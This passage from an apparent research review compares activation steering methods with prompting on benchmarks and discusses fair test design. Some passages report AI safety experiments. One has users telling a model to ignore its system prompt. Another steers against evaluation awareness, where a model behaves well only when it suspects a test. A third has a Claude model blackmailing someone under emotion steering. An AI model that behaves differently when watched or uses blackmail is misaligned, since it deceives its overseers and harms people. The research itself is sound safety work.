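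*Steer Like the LLM* took prompting itself as the model for a better edit. Its researchers ran the same replies with and without a steering prompt and measured how much the prompt changed each token's activation. The changes were large at some tokens and close to zero at others. They then trained an edit called PSR to reproduce them:

h → h + a × max(0, w·h + b) × v

Training chooses w, b and v. The strength depends on the activation but can't be negative. For comparison, they trained a fixed vector in the same way:

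| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| PSR, one layer | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Trained fixed vectors, every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| PSR, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

PSR applied at every layer beat prompting in both models, but most of its improvement over a difference in means came from training the vector and steering more layers. Letting the strength vary between tokens added 0.06 to 0.09 in three of the four comparisons and nothing in the fourth.

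Varying the strength helped far more with output formats. On format instructions from IFEval, a fixed vector at one layer raised Gemma 2 9B's success rate only from 11.4% to 13.4%. PSR at one layer raised it to 66.1%, and prompting raised it to 85.7%. The fixed vector and PSR were both trained on successful replies in this test. The researchers did not tune the overall strength of either, which may have hurt the fixed vector more. Fixed vectors at every layer reached 50.4%, so a fixed edit can produce some formats.

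Steering can also make prompting more effective. With PSR at one layer and the instruction in the prompt, the same model's success rate was 93.1%. In Mistral 7B, combining steering and prompting raised the success rate from 61.8% with prompting alone to 85.5%, though coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

### Better SAE features

SAE features also did better when researchers chose them differently, for example with Arad and colleagues' filter, which keeps features with a strong effect on the output. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) used a measure based on the model's confidence in its next token to choose features. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B, from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen2.5 3B. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, adding more of the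 top-ranked features didn't steadily improve any of the methods tested.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched each feature to the tag, such as "baseball", whose posts it fired on most consistently. They kept up to 50 matches per site and tuned the strength separately for each. In Gemma 2 9B, features for several sites scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but below prompting.

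Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because a label like "baseball" is easier to understand than many of the original descriptions. But the gap between prompting and steering nearly closed on the concept score alone, so easier labels can't explain all of steering's gain.

The result applies only to the features that were kept. Someone who starts with a particular concept, such as politeness, may find that no feature matches it well. AxBench avoids part of this problem by taking its concepts from the SAE's list, so a test that started from users' requests could be harder for SAEs.

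### Prompting and side effects

AxBench measures only relevance and fluency as side effects. Yang and colleagues added tests of knowledge, maths, social bias, truthfulness and refusal, among others. They combined 11 measures into one number:

side effects = average over the measures of (loss compared with the unsteered model) / (range of the measure)

No steering method had a larger effect than prompting without also having larger side effects. PSR at every layer came with average losses of 11% and 12% of the range in the 2B and 9B models. The table gives the changes in the three AxBench scores for the 2B model on English prompts, each on a scale from 0 to 2:

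| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| PSR, every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The difference in means had by far the smallest effect and the largest loss of fluency. PSR had a larger effect than prompting but lost over four times as much relevance.

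An equal weighting of 11 measures is arbitrary, so the researchers tried a million random weightings. When weights were drawn evenly, no other method beat prompting on both effect and side effects at once in more than 99.8% of the weightings. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, that share dropped to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model.

Although no method beat prompting in this sense, prompting isn't necessarily the best choice for every purpose. Each prompt was tested at only one strength, so someone who wants the concept to appear more strongly may still prefer PSR and accept the side effects. The wording of the prompt also matters. A fixed instruction to mention the concept gained only 0.77 and lost 0.30 in relevance, so it did much worse than prompts that another model had written for each concept.

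Prompting also had the best overall balance in Sprejer and colleagues' small test of Goodfire's Auto Steer, but partly because it changed so little. In Llama 70B, asking for a style raised the average style score by only 0.02, so prompting's high accuracy there doesn't show that the model can adopt a style without losing accuracy. Combining prompting with Auto Steer gave the strongest style in the 8B model, at 3.86, but accuracy was 53%, compared with 64% when no style was requested. In the 70B model, the combination produced less of the style than Auto Steer alone.

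Steering has a clearer advantage when users try to override a developer's instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues used RePS vectors to suppress 20 behaviours, such as including a telephone number, while users told the model to ignore its system prompt. The score combined suppression, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Model | System prompt before the request | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|
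| Gemma 3 12B | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.275 | 0.734 |

The system prompt worked less well in the larger model, perhaps because a model that is better at following instructions also follows the attacker's more closely. Without an attack, prompting suppressed ordinary concepts better than the steering vectors did. When the attack was a long list of examples that broke the rule, placing the system prompt after the user's request worked about as well as steering in the 12B model, but the model sometimes leaked the prompt's contents.

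### The same method in different papers

Scores for a single method vary widely between papers. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), for example, reports a much higher LoRA score than AxBench does. All the results below are for Gemma 2 2B and 500 AxBench concepts:

| Method | Where tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Wu, Arora and colleagues | 0.641 |
| LoRA, usual training | Wu, Yu and colleagues | 0.723 |
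| LoRA | *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* | 0.914 |
| Vector trained on example replies | Wu, Arora and colleagues | 0.001 |
| Vector trained on example replies | *Steer Like the LLM* | 0.504 |
| Vector trained on example replies | Wu, Yu and colleagues | 0.568 |

The methods in the last three rows all add one learned vector. Better training raised the score of this edit from almost zero to more than three times that of a difference in means. A paper that compared a new nonlinear edit with the vector that scored 0.001 could therefore report a very large gain without showing that nonlinearity helped.

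The LoRA score of 0.914 comes from a test with shorter replies and different instructions for each concept. The paper warns that its scores aren't comparable with the AxBench leaderboard, and it compares only methods it tested under the same conditions. In that test, a method the paper calls a shift adapter scored 0.867, which is 0.047 less than LoRA (95% interval 0.021 to 0.072).

Researchers usually know their own method best and spend more time tuning it, which can favor it in their tests. K-Steering beat difference-in-means vectors in its original tests, but gradient-based steering of the same kind scored below constant addition in a later multilingual comparison. FLAS beat prompting in its original tests. Yang and colleagues later tested it after training it on only 500 concepts, fewer than Jin and colleagues found it needed to beat prompting. The later test is a fair guide for someone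 who has 500 concepts to train on, but it doesn't refute the original result.

Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. In the RePS experiments, LoReFT had the highest score in the 2B model and the lowest in the 27B model.

LLM judges add more uncertainty. For AxBench, five people each rated 30 steered replies from Gemma 2 9B. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (correlations of 0.58 and 0.57), but neither agreement was strong. Averaging over hundreds of concepts reduces random errors but not a consistent bias. Jørgensen and Hansen found replies that clearly included the concept but got a 0 for it. GPT-4o-mini also wrote AxBench's example replies, so it may favour methods that learn to imitate its style.

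### What a fair test would hold constant

A test of whether a floor is better than fixed addition should use the same direction v for both edits. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from a better vector, and the AxBench scores show how large that effect can be. For methods that learn their own direction, the test can include a fixed vector trained on the same data, as the PSR experiments did.

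The methods being compared should also make the same average change. In the politeness example, adding 6 moves every token by 6, but a floor at 6 moves them by only 4.7 on average. A floor at 8 moves the three tokens by 12, 6 and 0, which averages 6. Comparing the floor at 8 with adding 6 therefore tests whether the same total change works better when more of it goes to the tokens where the feature is weakest.

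That comparison may not use either method at its best, so a second one should tune the strength separately for each method. Every method should get the same number of tuning runs, on prompts that the final test doesn't use. Yang and colleagues tested every single-layer method at layer 20, which is about 77% of the way through the 2B model but only 48% of the way through the 9B model. Using the same layer for every method is simple, but some methods may work better at other layers.

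Methods can also be compared at strengths that give equal output quality. *Steer Like the LLM* did this for persona traits by adjusting each method until its replies had an average coherence of 80 out of 100. With edits at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the trait score was 49.8 for a difference in means, 89.0 for a trained fixed vector, and 98.8 for PSR, which varies the strength. With edits at every layer, the trained fixed vectors scored 98.9 and PSR scored 99.2, so varying the strength made almost no difference.

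A test has to measure quality and effect on the same input. A method could make half of its replies full of the concept but unreadable, and the other half fluent but without the concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, it would average 1 for both concept and fluency. A method whose replies are all passable on both would get the same averages but be far more useful. The test should also compare each steered reply with the unsteered reply to the same prompt and count how many steering moved in the wrong direction.

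Test prompts should resemble the intended use, including ordinary requests that need no steering, long conversations, and tasks with several steps. *RealControlBench* (2026) partly does this by testing agents' decisions about tool use as well as instruction following, with prompting as one of its baselines.

### When the model pushes back

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* found that some models correct themselves partway through a steered reply. A test that stops after 64 or 128 tokens could miss the correction and overestimate steering's effect. A single score for the whole reply could hide the change. A better test would score a long reply at several points, both for the steered concept and for explicit corrections.

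Resistance also makes failures harder to interpret. If steering towards a feature doesn't change behaviour, the feature may be irrelevant, or later layers may have counteracted the steering. Trying several strengths and measuring the projection onto the feature at later layers would help distinguish these explanations.

Later layers don't always counteract steering. In the PSR experiments, steering Llama 3.2 3B at one layer initially made its activations less similar to those produced by a steering prompt than unsteered activations were. A few layers later, the steered activations were more similar than the unsteered ones. Later layers seem to have removed some of the abnormal part of the edit and kept some of its intended effect, which may help explain why a crude vector sometimes works so well.

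### Where a simple vector is enough

Anthropic used simple steering vectors to test how Claude Sonnet 4.5 is affected by evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test will look safer in ordinary tests than it is. The researchers therefore steered against the model's internal representations of being tested and checked how it behaved. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, cites this as a case where simple steering did better than more complex methods.

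Prompting would be a poor substitute here because telling a model that a situation is real might make it more suspicious, whereas steering leaves the text unchanged. A difference in means is also quick to build. Yang and colleagues found that it kept a relatively large share of its effect when trained on a few examples, while PSR, FLAS and LoRA needed more examples.

Steering that is too unreliable for a product can still be useful in an audit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 2% of 1,000 test scenarios without steering, in 3% with random vectors of the same length, and in 12% with a vector meant to reduce evaluation awareness. The rise from 3% to 12% is a strong reason to investigate, even if the vector has no effect in many scenarios and spoils some replies. The researchers can read all 120 transcripts and discard those in which the model was merely confused. A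 company that added the same vector to a chatbot would have to trust every reply, including replies to requests nobody had anticipated.

The random vectors in this example check for general damage, but not for whether the real vector also changes something else, such as caution or obedience. Building several vectors from different examples would help, since they are less likely to share a flaw. If misbehaviour didn't rise, the result would also be inconclusive, because the vector might stop the model from mentioning the test without stopping it from recognising one.

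Anthropic's success shows that a simple vector can be good enough for an important audit. The audit was not a controlled comparison of the vector with a cap or a gate that uses the same direction. Those edits might have caused fewer side effects, but that may matter little in an audit if the vector's effect is already clear.

Jørgensen and Hansen similarly consider feature steering less useful in a product, because it does "controlled" damage to the model, but valuable in research as a way to check what a feature does. If adding a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably right, even if the writing is poor.

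Even a causal test can mislead if it uses only one steering strength. In April 2026, Anthropic reported experiments with emotion vectors in a scenario where a Claude model could use a secret to blackmail someone. Moderate steering with the "angry" vector made blackmail more common. Under strong steering, the model instead revealed the secret to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Someone who tested only the strong setting and counted only blackmail might have concluded that anger makes the model safer. To avoid this mistake, researchers can test a range of strengths to find where the behaviour changes, and read the replies to see what the model does instead.
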